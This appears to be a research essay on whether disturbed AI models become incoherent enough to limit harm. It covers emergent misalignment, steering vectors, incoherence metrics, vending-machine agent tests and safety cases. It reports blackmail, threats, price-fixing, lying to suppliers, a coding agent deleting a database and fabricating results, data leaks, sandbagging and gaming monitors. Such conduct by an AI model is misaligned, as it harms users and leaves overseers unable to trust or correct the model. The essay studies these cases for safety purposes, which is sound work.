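Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer programming requests with insecure code. The models then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming, including questions about power and harming people. Researchers call this spread from one narrow kind of bad behaviour to many others emergent misalignment.

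The first of these models often wrote incoherently, but this depended on their training data and was not a necessary result of broad misalignment. Edward Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up extreme sports. These models were misaligned more often than the earlier ones, and 99% of their answers were coherent, up from 67%.

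This is probably because bad medical advice is still ordinary English prose. A model trained to imitate it learns to write clear paragraphs as well as to give harmful advice, whereas a model trained on insecure code learns to write code and may produce it even when asked about marriage. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models trained on the same three kinds of advice with 168 prompts outside the training topics. The subject of the advice made little difference. The medical, financial and sports models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time.

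Cao and colleagues, who found that misconduct rose and then fell sharply as steering got stronger, also compared steering with the fine-tuning from which they derived their steering vector. The vector is the average difference between the activations of a model fine-tuned on insecure code and those of the original model, so adding it to the original reproduces part of the effect of fine-tuning. The table shows how often four of their six models gave harmful answers to one set of harmful requests, counting only answers that scored above 50 out of 100 for coherence.

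| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

Steering produced more coherent harmful answers than fine-tuning in all six models, and again on a second set of requests. The steered models' answers were also more relevant. On a 100-point scale of unwanted programming content, harmful answers averaged 40 for the fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B and 11 for the steered version. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code did not have a comparable effect, so the increase in misconduct came from the particular steering direction.

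These results came from favourable settings. The researchers stopped steering after the first few tokens of each answer, which probably helped the rest stay coherent, and steering at slightly later layers almost eliminated the effect. The test also measures something narrower than emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues' models could still refuse openly harmful requests while giving misaligned answers to open-ended questions. Cao and colleagues used openly harmful requests, so their vector may have worked partly by suppressing refusals, much as a jailbreak does. An answer to a single question also can't show strategic coherence, only textual coherence.

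### Why selection and training remove the cost

Perturbations tend to reduce a model's competence when they give it extra work, as disguised prompts do, or change more of its computation than the misconduct requires, as crude steering does. Renaming a tool, removing refusals by fine-tuning, or leaving an agent no honest way to reach its goal does little of either, and the measured losses in competence are correspondingly small.

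If the cost comes from side effects, an attacker can look for a perturbation with fewer of them. Suppose that only one in twenty perturbations that produce misconduct leaves the model's competence intact. An attacker who tries 100 of them, chosen independently, has a chance of

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

of finding at least one. An experiment that tried a single perturbation at random would find a large loss of competence 95% of the time. Both results would be correct, but only the first would describe the risk from a determined attacker. The jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested show the same gap between the average and the best: 7.7% for the typical attack on Opus 4.6 and about 2% for the optimised one.

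Fine-tuning searches more efficiently than trial and error. At each step, it adjusts the weights to make the example answers more probable. If those answers are harmful and well written, an adjustment that pushes the model toward gibberish makes them less probable, so training corrects it. This explains why the second generation of misaligned models could behave worse and write better than the first. It may also explain why the vector that Cao and colleagues used did relatively little damage at moderate strength, since it points toward activations that a working model produces.

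However, selection preserves only the abilities it tests. The optimised attack reduced Opus's performance by about 2% on science questions, but by considerably more when the model worked as an agent. Zhu and colleagues think the attack text displaced the task instructions, and that an attacker targeting agents would optimise the text for them. Until someone does, competence at answering questions is weak evidence of competence at a long task. Similarly, fine-tuning a model on single paragraphs of bad advice does not train it to keep a secret for a week.

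Desperation that arises without an attacker might impair a model's competence more, because nobody has chosen a form of it that leaves competence intact. But developers train agents on long, difficult tasks in which they often fail several times before succeeding. That training reinforces whatever internal states allow an agent to keep working after repeated failure. If desperation is one of those states, the agent will have had a lot of practice at working competently while desperate. This is speculative, but it would fit Claude Mythos Preview's inventiveness during its 847 attempts to get past a broken tool.

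## Whether failures become less coherent as models and tasks grow

Developers keep releasing more capable models and giving them longer tasks. If capable agents lose track of what they are doing on long tasks more often than weak ones, a hostile agent may undermine its own plans. But if they do so less often, experiments on small models and short tasks overstate how much incompetence would limit the harm from such an agent.

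The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess" theory of intelligence in 2023. It holds that more intelligent entities behave less coherently, meaning that their behaviour is harder to explain as the pursuit of a single goal. The first evidence for the theory was a small survey.

### The survey behind the hot mess theory

Four people drew up lists of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and institutions, 60 entities in all. Five people then ranked the entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell them the hypothesis. The entities ranked as smarter tended to be ranked as less coherent, among living creatures, AI models and organizations alike.

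The survey shows how a few scientists use the word "coherent", and they disagreed widely about which entities are coherent. Simple things may look coherent because they do so little. Nearly everything an oak tree does helps it grow, whereas a large company does thousands of things for many reasons and still achieves far more of its goals. People can also name an institution because it is clever or because it is single-minded, so the two qualities could be negatively correlated among the institutions they name even if they are unrelated in general.

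Sohl-Dickstein also acknowledged that a smarter entity might be more effective even if it is less coherent. Suppose effectiveness is raw ability multiplied by the share of it that serves the goal. If raw ability doubles while that share falls from 80% to 60%, effectiveness rises by half. A model's harmful plans could therefore work more often even as a smaller share of its ability serves them.

### Measuring incoherence in models

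Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the authors. They asked models the same questions at least 30 times each and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, so it is large when the model makes the same mistake every time. Variance measures how much the individual answers scatter around their average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

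incoherence = variance / error

For example, suppose two models each answer a four-option question ten times. We can write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest, and measure error as the average squared distance from the right answer.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong answers | The same wrong option 6 times | Each of the 3 wrong options twice |
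| Error | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Bias² | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Variance | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Incoherence | 40% | 60% |

The models are equally accurate, but model B's mistakes are less predictable. Model A has an incoherence of 40% even though all its mistakes are identical, because it doesn't always make them.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge, 500 programming problems, and questions about how a model would respond to situations such as being disconnected. For the main multiple-choice results, Hägele and colleagues based the split on the logarithms of probabilities, but the squared-distance version gave similar results.

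In every model and every kind of task, incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or, in the programming tasks, with the number of actions. Some of this increase could reflect difficulty, since models reason longer about hard questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median for that question were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more incoherent.

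Model size had a less consistent effect. The researchers ranked general-knowledge questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions and tended to make less coherent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3's errors did not become less coherent with size, even on the hardest questions. Reasoning length predicted incoherence better than model size did.

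The clearest case of larger models being less coherent comes from an artificial task. Researchers trained very small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. The result is relevant to a hostile agent, which would also have to pursue a goal over many steps, but these transformers are thousands of times smaller than deployed models.

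Two methods made errors more coherent. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget helped slightly in most cases. Averaging many answers helped more, because averaging E independent answers divides the variance by E. An agent can't average an action it has already taken, such as sending a threatening email, but it could draft 32 versions before sending one.

Hägele and colleagues take their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. They exclude goals that developers mistakenly train into a model, which it could still pursue coherently. They believe the training goal and the intended goal were practically the same on their tasks.

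### What the measure leaves out

The paper drew strong criticism, much of it about the word "incoherence". The measure compares separate runs and doesn't test whether the actions within one run serve a goal, which is what strategic coherence requires. A model that always gives the same wrong answer therefore counts as perfectly coherent. The measure would also label a skilled poker player incoherent for bluffing at random, even though good strategy requires it. A co-author agreed that the term had caused confusion and said the measure captures how consistent errors are across samples. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence" instead.

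The difference matters a great deal for blackmail. Suppose that a model commits blackmail in a share p of its runs, and that we score each run as 1 for blackmail and 0 otherwise. The average error is p, the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), so

incoherence = p(1 − p) / p = 1 − p

When Anthropic steered an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 toward desperation, its blackmail rate rose from 22% to 72% of runs. By this formula, its incoherence fell from 78% to 28%, regardless of how competent its threats were. A model that blackmailed flawlessly but in only one run out of a hundred would have an incoherence of 99%.

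Critics made a similar point using the example of a model whose variance is 0.001 and whose bias is a thousand times smaller. Nearly all its error is variance, but it makes so few errors that it could carry out almost any plan. One author replied that such a model would still be safer than one with mostly bias, because any unintended goal would differ between copies of the model and over time. Such variation might prevent a conspiracy among copies or a scheme that takes months, but it offers little protection against blackmail that one copy can finish in an afternoon.

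The same author argued that a model with a hidden goal would show up as bias, since it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. But this bias would appear only where the model acts on that goal. If it behaves well during testing and waits for a better opportunity, testers can measure only its ordinary mistakes, which may well be random.

More mistakes are not enough to explain the finding about long reasoning. By the formula above, if a model's failure rate on a single pass-or-fail task rises from 10% to 50%, incoherence falls from 90% to 50%. This counts against another objection, that the finding is trivial because harder tasks produce more mistakes and mistakes are random.

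A subtler version of the objection is harder to dismiss. On many questions, a short argument can support only one or two answers, while a long one can support almost any. Answers from long attempts at the same question would then vary more because of the question itself, and comparing attempts of equal accuracy does not rule this out. Length would still correlate with incoherence, but the extra reasoning would not be the cause.

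Critics also objected that the paper overstated the effect of size. As the Gemma 3 models grew, their incoherence fell on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. The revised blog post calls the relationship between intelligence and incoherence "inconsistent", which is fair.

Finally, the two sides disagree about what to expect from training. Hägele and colleagues argue that very few of the possible systems that change over time act as optimizers of a fixed goal, so coherence will take considerable effort to achieve. Critics answered that very few of those systems write grammatical English either, yet training produces models that do. Companies are making the effort to train coherent models because customers want agents that can finish long projects. The author replied that companies reduce total error, not the share of it that comes from variance. But total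 error matters more to someone worried about harmful plans, because an agent that rarely makes mistakes will rarely bungle a plan.

### Early breakdowns on long tasks

Long agent runs provide more direct evidence because testers can watch whether an agent keeps working toward one goal. *MerchantBench*, a test in which agents run an online shop, defines long-term coherence as preserving purposeful behaviour over a long period while adapting to new evidence. This is close to strategic coherence.

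*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes an early test of this kind. An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine, paying a daily fee of $2. It has to find suppliers, order goods, set prices and restock. Each step is easy, but a run can last for 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, although it sold nothing in the worst one. A person who tried the task once finished with $844.

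The failures usually started with a small misunderstanding. An agent assumed that an order had arrived in the morning when it was due later that day, tried to restock and got an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. Instead, one Sonnet agent tried to close the business, reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime, and eventually declared that the business no longer existed under the laws of physics.

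Claude 3.5 Haiku's breakdown resembles a failed attempt at coercion. It wrongly concluded that a supplier had taken its money and sent nothing, when the goods had arrived after it checked. It threatened the supplier with legal action every day, shortening the deadline from 30 days to one second. By then it was demanding $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50. The supplier could not comply within one second, so the threat could not work as coercion. The agent kept sending readable, threatening emails long after it had lost any chance of being paid.

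Such breakdowns can be temporary. Gemini 2.0 Flash announced that its business had failed, spent hundreds of messages complaining of existential dread, and began to narrate its despair as a story. While telling the story, it reread an old email, realized its goods had arrived, restocked the machine and made some sales. A hostile agent might also return to its plan after a long period of confusion.

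Full memory doesn't seem to explain the agents' failures. The agents could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of their history, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling an average of 51 days after it reached that limit. Across nine models, the day the memory filled up was only weakly correlated (0.17) with the day sales stopped. Nine averages are too few to rule out a modest effect, but Backlund and Petersson also found that one model did worse with a larger memory.

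### Repeated failure and the role of training

Whether a model becomes distressed or incoherent after repeated failure depends heavily on how its developer trained it. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave nine models tasks that included impossible number puzzles and repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. Another model rated each response from 0 to 10 for expressed frustration. Over eight turns, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3's average score rose from 1.5 to 5.5, and some of its answers became broken sentences and rows of sad faces. Gemini models also berated themselves, but their answers stayed readable. In the other families, including Claude, GPT and Qwen, fewer than 1% of responses showed strong frustration.

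The difference seems to arise late in training. Soligo and colleagues had Gemma, Qwen and OLMo continue partly written answers, both before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. Before this training, the three models expressed similar amounts of distress. The training increased distress in Gemma and reduced it in Qwen and OLMo.

The researchers also trained Gemma to prefer calm answers over frustrated ones, using only 280 preference pairs. Strongly frustrated responses fell from 35% to 0.3%, and scores on maths and reasoning tests did not drop. The experiment can't show how much the distress had impaired Gemma's problem-solving, because the puzzles were impossible. But developers who want a reliable product have good reason to remove such breakdowns, and this result suggests they can do so without making the model less capable.

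### Longer tasks and newer models

Agents fail more often on longer tasks. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks. Average success fell from 76% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52% on those that take at least two hours. The decline depended on the kind of task. On a scale that gives credit for partial success, programming scores fell from 0.90 to 0.44, while document processing scores hardly changed.

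They also report that the strongest models "melt down" most often. On the longest tasks, they detected meltdowns in 19% of runs by DeepSeek V3 and 13% by MiniMax M2.5, compared with at most 4% for the other eight models. This looks like support for the hot mess theory, but the way they detect a meltdown makes it doubtful. They measure how varied an agent's last five tool calls are, using entropy, and flag a meltdown when it rises above 1.711 bits. Three different tools can give at most

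log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits

so an agent has to use at least four different tools in quick succession to trigger the alarm. An agent stuck calling one tool over and over has an entropy of zero and would never trigger it. DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 were also among the best at completing the longest tasks, so some of their "meltdowns" may have been ordinary work that needed several tools.

The study's results also show why capable models can look incoherent across repeated runs. On the two longest groups of tasks, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 5% of runs and DeepSeek V3 in 83%. If each model's chance of success were the same on every task, the formula from the blackmail example would make Llama's incoherence 5% and DeepSeek's 83%, so Llama would count as more coherent only because it almost always fails.

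Khanal and colleagues cite a finding by the evaluator METR that the length of tasks leading models can complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024. If today's agents lose track of an hour-long plan, agents a year or two from now may therefore be able to follow it, even if they still lose track of week-long plans.

Recent vending tests are harder than the original. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version that lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a competition in which three models ran rival machines for a simulated year. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The agents began coordinating prices once they learned they would compete. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a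 minimum price and soon sold below it, which could have been a lapse or a deliberate trick to win customers.

Some misconduct by newer agents is well organized. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so it could dictate the competitor's prices. Claude also lied to a supplier about having a lower quote. In other business simulations by Andon Labs, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Starting a cartel takes more planning than sending a furious email, because the agent has to find a partner with a shared interest and offer terms the partner will accept.

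More capable models do not always misbehave more. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often than its predecessors, and had dropped their other deceptive practices. It also performed worse. At its "Max" effort setting, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens as at "High" and had to condense its record of earlier events more than twice as often. This is one way longer reasoning could make an agent less coherent over a long run, since each summary may leave out something the agent needs later.

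These results suggest that serious breakdowns have become less common in leading models, but they don't measure how much less. An average balance can hide a run that collapsed, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average did in the original test. The testers also didn't steer the agents toward anger or desperation, so an agent that can organize a cartel in its normal state might still bungle one when perturbed.

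## Whether lost coherence can serve as a safety margin

A developer might accept that perturbed models attempt more harm and still feel fairly safe, on the grounds that such models would bungle it. The case for relying on this has four premises:

1. A model that intends serious harm is usually in a disturbed state, such as rage or desperation.
2. The disturbance reduces the model's strategic competence by a larger factor than it raises its misaligned intent.
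3. A model with less strategic competence does less harm.
4. All of this will remain true of later models.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview makes a similar argument. Like the equation for strategic success, it starts from the point that a model has to both attempt harm and succeed. It then considers misalignment that appears only in certain contexts and may be left over from pretraining. Anthropic thinks blackmail by Claude models began this way. It sees no reason to expect such misbehaviour to be coherent, strategic or covert, so it doesn't expect significant harm from it, "at least at current capability levels".

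Anthropic does not claim that emotion causes the incoherence, and it also relies on monitoring and security. It acknowledges that the context triggering the misbehaviour might happen to offer a good opportunity for it, though it expects this to be rare. But the trigger and the opportunity can have a common source. In the blackmail test, the model finds both the news of its replacement and the means to resist it in one inbox. The researchers arranged that coincidence, but an agent with wide access to a company's files could run into a similar one.

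### Misconduct without a disturbance

The steering experiments are evidence against the idea that dangerous models are usually disturbed. Claude could cheat in a composed tone, and Mythos Preview took more destructive actions in relaxed states. Training on bad advice also produced models that were broadly misaligned and almost always coherent.

Anthropic reports a more recent incident in which Claude Mythos 5 worked hard to get a malicious package onto PyPI, a public site that supplies most Python software. The model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make that evidence clearer, the model still took offensive actions. A model can evidently hold, or profess, a false belief that its actions aren't real and still carry out a long technical attack.

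A defender of the argument could reasonably make a smaller claim, that a safeguard against disturbed models is worth having even though they are only part of the danger. If disturbed models cause a share d of all expected harm, and incoherence prevents a fraction r of that share, it prevents d × r of the total. For example, if d were 30% and r were 50%, incoherence would prevent 15% of all expected harm. But nobody knows the real value of d, and it may be lowest for the most serious harms, because a calm model should be better at hiding what it does.

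### Small losses over long plans

The measurements so far do not show that perturbing a model's internal states reduces its ability to carry out a misaligned strategy more than it increases its inclination to pursue one. Steering Claude toward desperation more than tripled its blackmail rate, and the published rates don't show whether its competence fell enough to offset that increase.

But most of these experiments used short tasks, and a small loss of reliability compounds over a long one. Suppose a disturbance lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 97%. The chance of completing a five-step plan falls only from 95% to 86%, but for a hundred-step plan it falls from 37% to 5%. The model would then have to attempt hundred-step plans nearly eight times as often to complete as many as before.

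This is probably the best argument for expecting disturbed models to fail, but it has weaknesses. In a model that almost never misbehaves, intent can rise by much more than a factor of eight. The calculation also assumes that one mistake ruins the plan, but agents can often retry a failed step. It assumes too that the disturbance lasts throughout, which is unlikely for a plan that takes weeks. And compounding errors don't protect against harm that takes a single step.

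### Harm that needs no strategy

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The deletion required no secrecy, leverage or timing.

The agent's behaviour afterwards was deceptive but clumsy. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, it fabricated test results and data, and wrongly claimed that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and, as the blogger Vanlightly recounts, recovered the data. If Lemkin had believed the agent, the loss could have been permanent.

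SFist (2025) reports that the agent, explaining its mistake afterward, wrote that it had "panicked". Models' reports about their internal states are unreliable, so the case doesn't show that a disturbance caused the deletion.

The false claim about the rollback may not have been a strategy either. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deception that arises as a side effect of training from deception that a model selects to advance an objective. Both can produce the same false statement. Lost coherence would interfere with a lie that serves a plan, but it would not stop a model from giving confident wrong answers and might make them more common.

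Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe several more cases in *Agents of Chaos*. They gave agents email accounts, chat access and control of a computer, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. One researcher told an agent called Ash a secret, then asked it to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with the researcher's approval it reset its whole email setup. This didn't delete the email, which was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, and Ash's owner had to reinstall the software by hand.

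Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number when someone other than its owner asked for it directly. A single message asking for the full email instead got the agent to send it, with the number and bank details included. Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses and did not estimate how often they occur.

People have caused far larger losses without any strategy. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) cites two examples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases someone had access to an important system and the ordinary checks failed.

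The defender can answer that the worst outcomes still require strategy. Anthropic's risk update concentrates on threats such as planting hidden flaws in code, corrupting the training data of future models, and running an unauthorized copy of a model inside the company. Most of these depend on concealment, so incoherence should make them harder to carry out. The table gives a rough judgement of how much harder.

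| Harm | What the model has to keep up | Likely protection from lost coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a database | Nothing after the command | Almost none |
| Leaking a private email | Nothing after sending it | Almost none |
| Planting a flaw in code | A flaw that passes review | Some |
| Blackmail | Secrecy and a credible threat until the victim gives in | Considerable |
| Running a hidden copy of itself | Concealment for as long as the copy runs | Considerable, while the disturbance lasts |
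| Doing poor safety research on purpose | Results that look like honest work | Little |

The threat in the last row is an exception among the slow ones because an incoherent model does poor research. A company that relies on that research may reach the same false conclusions whether the model's errors are deliberate or caused by incoherence, although reviewers should find the incoherent model's errors easier to spot.

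### What engineers require of a safety margin

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman explains safety factors with the example of a bridge. Engineers may build a bridge to withstand three times its expected load, to allow for unexpected loads and hidden flaws in the material. If a beam cracks under the expected load, the design has failed, even if the crack goes only a third of the way through and the bridge stays up.

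Feynman was writing about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a rubber seal in one of the rockets to a depth of one third of its radius. An experiment had shown that a seal failed only when cut one full radius deep, so NASA officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all. Nobody understood why some eroded more than others, so nobody could be confident that the next one wouldn't erode three times as much.

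The angry model that revealed the affair to the whole company is like the eroded seal, because it had already done something its developers would forbid, and nobody fully understands why it failed as a blackmailer. Anyone who counts that failure as a safety margin is reasoning as the NASA officials did.

A real reserve has a known size. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) gives an example of the precision a safety argument might need: 99% confidence that a model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each test task. If the model fails in all of n independent attempts, this requires

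0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.01

or about 4,600 attempts. The blackmail experiment on Gemma 3 12B had at most 20 runs per condition. With the same confidence, 20 failures in 20 attempts would show only that the success rate is below 21%.

The safety margin also has to hold under the conditions the system will meet. Deployed agents read upsetting emails, fail repeatedly at tasks, and face attackers who look for prompts that leave competence intact. They don't usually have a vector added to their activations at every token. Feynman argues that when some samples of an engine part fail early in testing, engineers should set the limit by those samples and not by the ones that lasted. With a hostile model, the equivalent of an early failure is a run in which the model stays competent, so a developer should set the limit by those runs and not by the average.

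A safety margin must also remain when the hazard arrives, as a bridge's extra strength does under heavy traffic. In a perturbed model, the same disturbance produces both the hostility and the incompetence, and nothing ensures that the incompetence rises with the hostility. If the agent calms down but still pursues revenge, it is competent again and still dangerous. Barrett and colleagues also point out that AI systems are more likely than human employees to fail in the same way at the same time. If one copy of a model stays competent when enraged, thousands of others probably do too.

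Finally, normal work must not use up the safety margin. Developers spend a lot of money making agents reliable on long and frustrating tasks, and every improvement removes some of the incompetence that this argument depends on. Complacency can also erode the margin. Feynman found that NASA's standards had gradually loosened because officials treated each successful flight as evidence that the next would be safe. A developer could just as easily treat each failed attempt at misconduct by its models as evidence that the next will fail too.

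### How inability arguments differ

Developers already argue that some models are safe because they are incapable. They do this in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) illustrates the kinds of argument a developer can make with a robber and a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant, who couldn't steal the diamond even if nobody guarded it.

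To make such an argument about a model, testers list the ways it could cause a catastrophe and devise safer tasks that it would have to be able to do to cause one. They train the model on those tasks and show that it still fails. They can then give it easier versions to see how far it is from succeeding, and so whether there is a safety margin.

A model that loses coherence when perturbed is like a burglar who often drinks before a job but can steal the diamond when sober. Testers who try to bring out the model's best performance will find its normal competence, so lost coherence does not show that the model is unable to carry out a misaligned strategy. A safety argument from lost coherence must also show that the model never has misaligned intent without the disturbance.

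Even ordinary inability arguments are becoming harder to make. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) observes that companies have mostly relied on these arguments so far. Clymer and colleagues expected the arguments to scale poorly, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also expects developers to need another strategy once models can hide their misalignment and cause harm.

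DeepMind published an inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled people and a basic understanding of its own situation to do severe harm, and that Gemini did not have both. Barrett and colleagues reviewed the case and found only weak evidence that Gemini would lack these abilities in actual use. DeepMind had not proved the model wasn't sandbagging. Nor had it explained what would invalidate the case, although developers were working to improve several of the abilities in question.

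Anthropic's reports show that unreliability can quickly stop being reassuring. The *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 lists "limited reliability on complex tasks" under the claim that the model could not undermine its alignment assessment. The update for its successor, Mythos Preview, describes a model that is highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that take a specialist hours or days. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so the higher estimate is not itself evidence that the models had become more coherent.

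The defender could limit the argument to one model at a time, give it an expiry date and repeat the tests before each release. That would address much of the worry about later models. But DeepMind's paper on technical safety points out that a model with a misaligned goal has an incentive to undermine the tests. A capable model might fake incoherence under pressure, just as it might pretend to be bad at arithmetic, and the developer would then record a safety margin that did not exist.

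### Plans that outlast the disturbance

A disturbance might also do harm after it has passed. A model could adopt a plan while in a desperate state and then pursue it with normal competence once that state subsides, much as a person can plot revenge in anger and carry it out with a clear head. The evidence for this hypothesis is indirect.

It would not have to happen often to matter. In the invented example used earlier, the strongly perturbed model attempts harm in 80% of runs and has a competence of 10%, while the calm model has a competence of 80%. Let k be the share of attempts that the model finishes after it has calmed down. The rate of strategic success is then

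S = 0.8 × [0.1 × (1 − k) + 0.8 × k]

If k is zero, S is 8%, half the 16% for a model that was never perturbed. S rises to 16% when k reaches one in seven. Above that, the perturbation makes successful harm more likely, however incompetent the model was while perturbed.

The closest evidence comes from tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which place a model partway through a task where sabotage has already begun. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, report that Mythos Preview continued the sabotage at twice the rate of its predecessors. A model can therefore take up a harmful plan it finds in its own history. These tests do not show whether a model is more or less likely to continue a plan it formed in desperation.

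Many agents have somewhere to store such a plan. Those in *Agents of Chaos* could edit their own instruction and memory files, and the software put instructions from these files into the model's context on every turn. Anything an agent wrote in these files while disturbed could still influence it after the disturbance ended.

In one case, pressure produced a commitment that outlasted the conversation, though not a hostile one. Ash had published the names of six researchers without their consent. One of them kept demanding amends and dismissed each offer as inadequate. Ash deleted the researchers' details from its memory files, then agreed to leave the chat server and stopped helping other people there. It maintained for over an hour that it was leaving, but agreed to stay as soon as its owner sent a message saying that the server belonged to Ash. Nobody measured Ash's activations, so we don't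 know whether its internal state had been disturbed or had recovered.

Calming down could also make a model safer, since it might reread a plan it wrote while furious and reject it, just as some steered models interrupt themselves and return to the subject. Researchers could test this by steering a model toward desperation while it writes a plan into its memory file, then removing the steering vector and recording whether the model carries out the plan. Giving the same file to a fresh copy of the model would show whether the written plan alone is enough to make a model act on it. Repeating the test with plans written under matched random steering would show whether a calm model is more likely to follow plans written in desperation.

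### Breakdown as a warning sign

Visible breakdown is more useful as an alarm than as a safety margin. When an agent writes "This is getting desperate" in its code comments, software can pause it and alert a person. The alarm works even if the agent is still competent, as long as distress is more common when something is going wrong.

Suppose that 1% of runs involve misconduct, and that the model shows visible distress in 40% of those and in 2% of the rest. An alarm triggered by distress would go off in about 2.4% of runs, and 17% of those would involve misconduct, which is high enough to make them well worth checking. But 0.6% of the runs with no alarm would also involve misconduct, which is not much better than the 1% rate across all runs. Developers can therefore act on signs of distress without treating their absence as evidence of safety.

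Calmer states are also a sensible target for training. Steering Gemma 3 12B mildly toward calm greatly reduced blackmail without making its output incoherent. Training another Gemma model on calm answers nearly eliminated its outbursts without lowering its test scores. The benefit comes from lower intent or better behaviour, so it doesn't depend on the model being bad at causing harm. But calm alone is not enough, because relaxed states made Mythos Preview more careless.

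Training could remove the signs of distress but leave the misconduct. If it cut visible distress in the example from 40% of the bad runs to 5%, but the model misbehaved just as often, the alarm would miss 95% of the misconduct instead of 60%, even though the transcripts would look better.

Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* discusses a similar result for a different warning sign, the model's mentions that it might be in a test. Anthropic used steering to make these mentions less frequent, but the steering had little effect on awareness that the model did not put into words. This is not evidence about distress, but it shows that an intervention can change what a model writes about its situation more than what it represents internally.

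Peiris raises the same possibility for calm, since a model may keep responding to a lack of good options, but in a gentler tone. She proposes measuring emotion vectors in simulated international crises because three leading models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of such crises in a study by Kenneth Payne. If the models escalate without any sign of emotional disturbance, monitoring their emotions would give no warning.

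A developer who trains a model to be calmer should therefore compare its rate of misconduct, and its activations when it fails repeatedly, before and after the training. Keeping some monitors out of training would also help, because the model would then not learn to satisfy them. If the desperation vector's activation still rises as before while the text stays cheerful, the training has mainly changed the model's tone.
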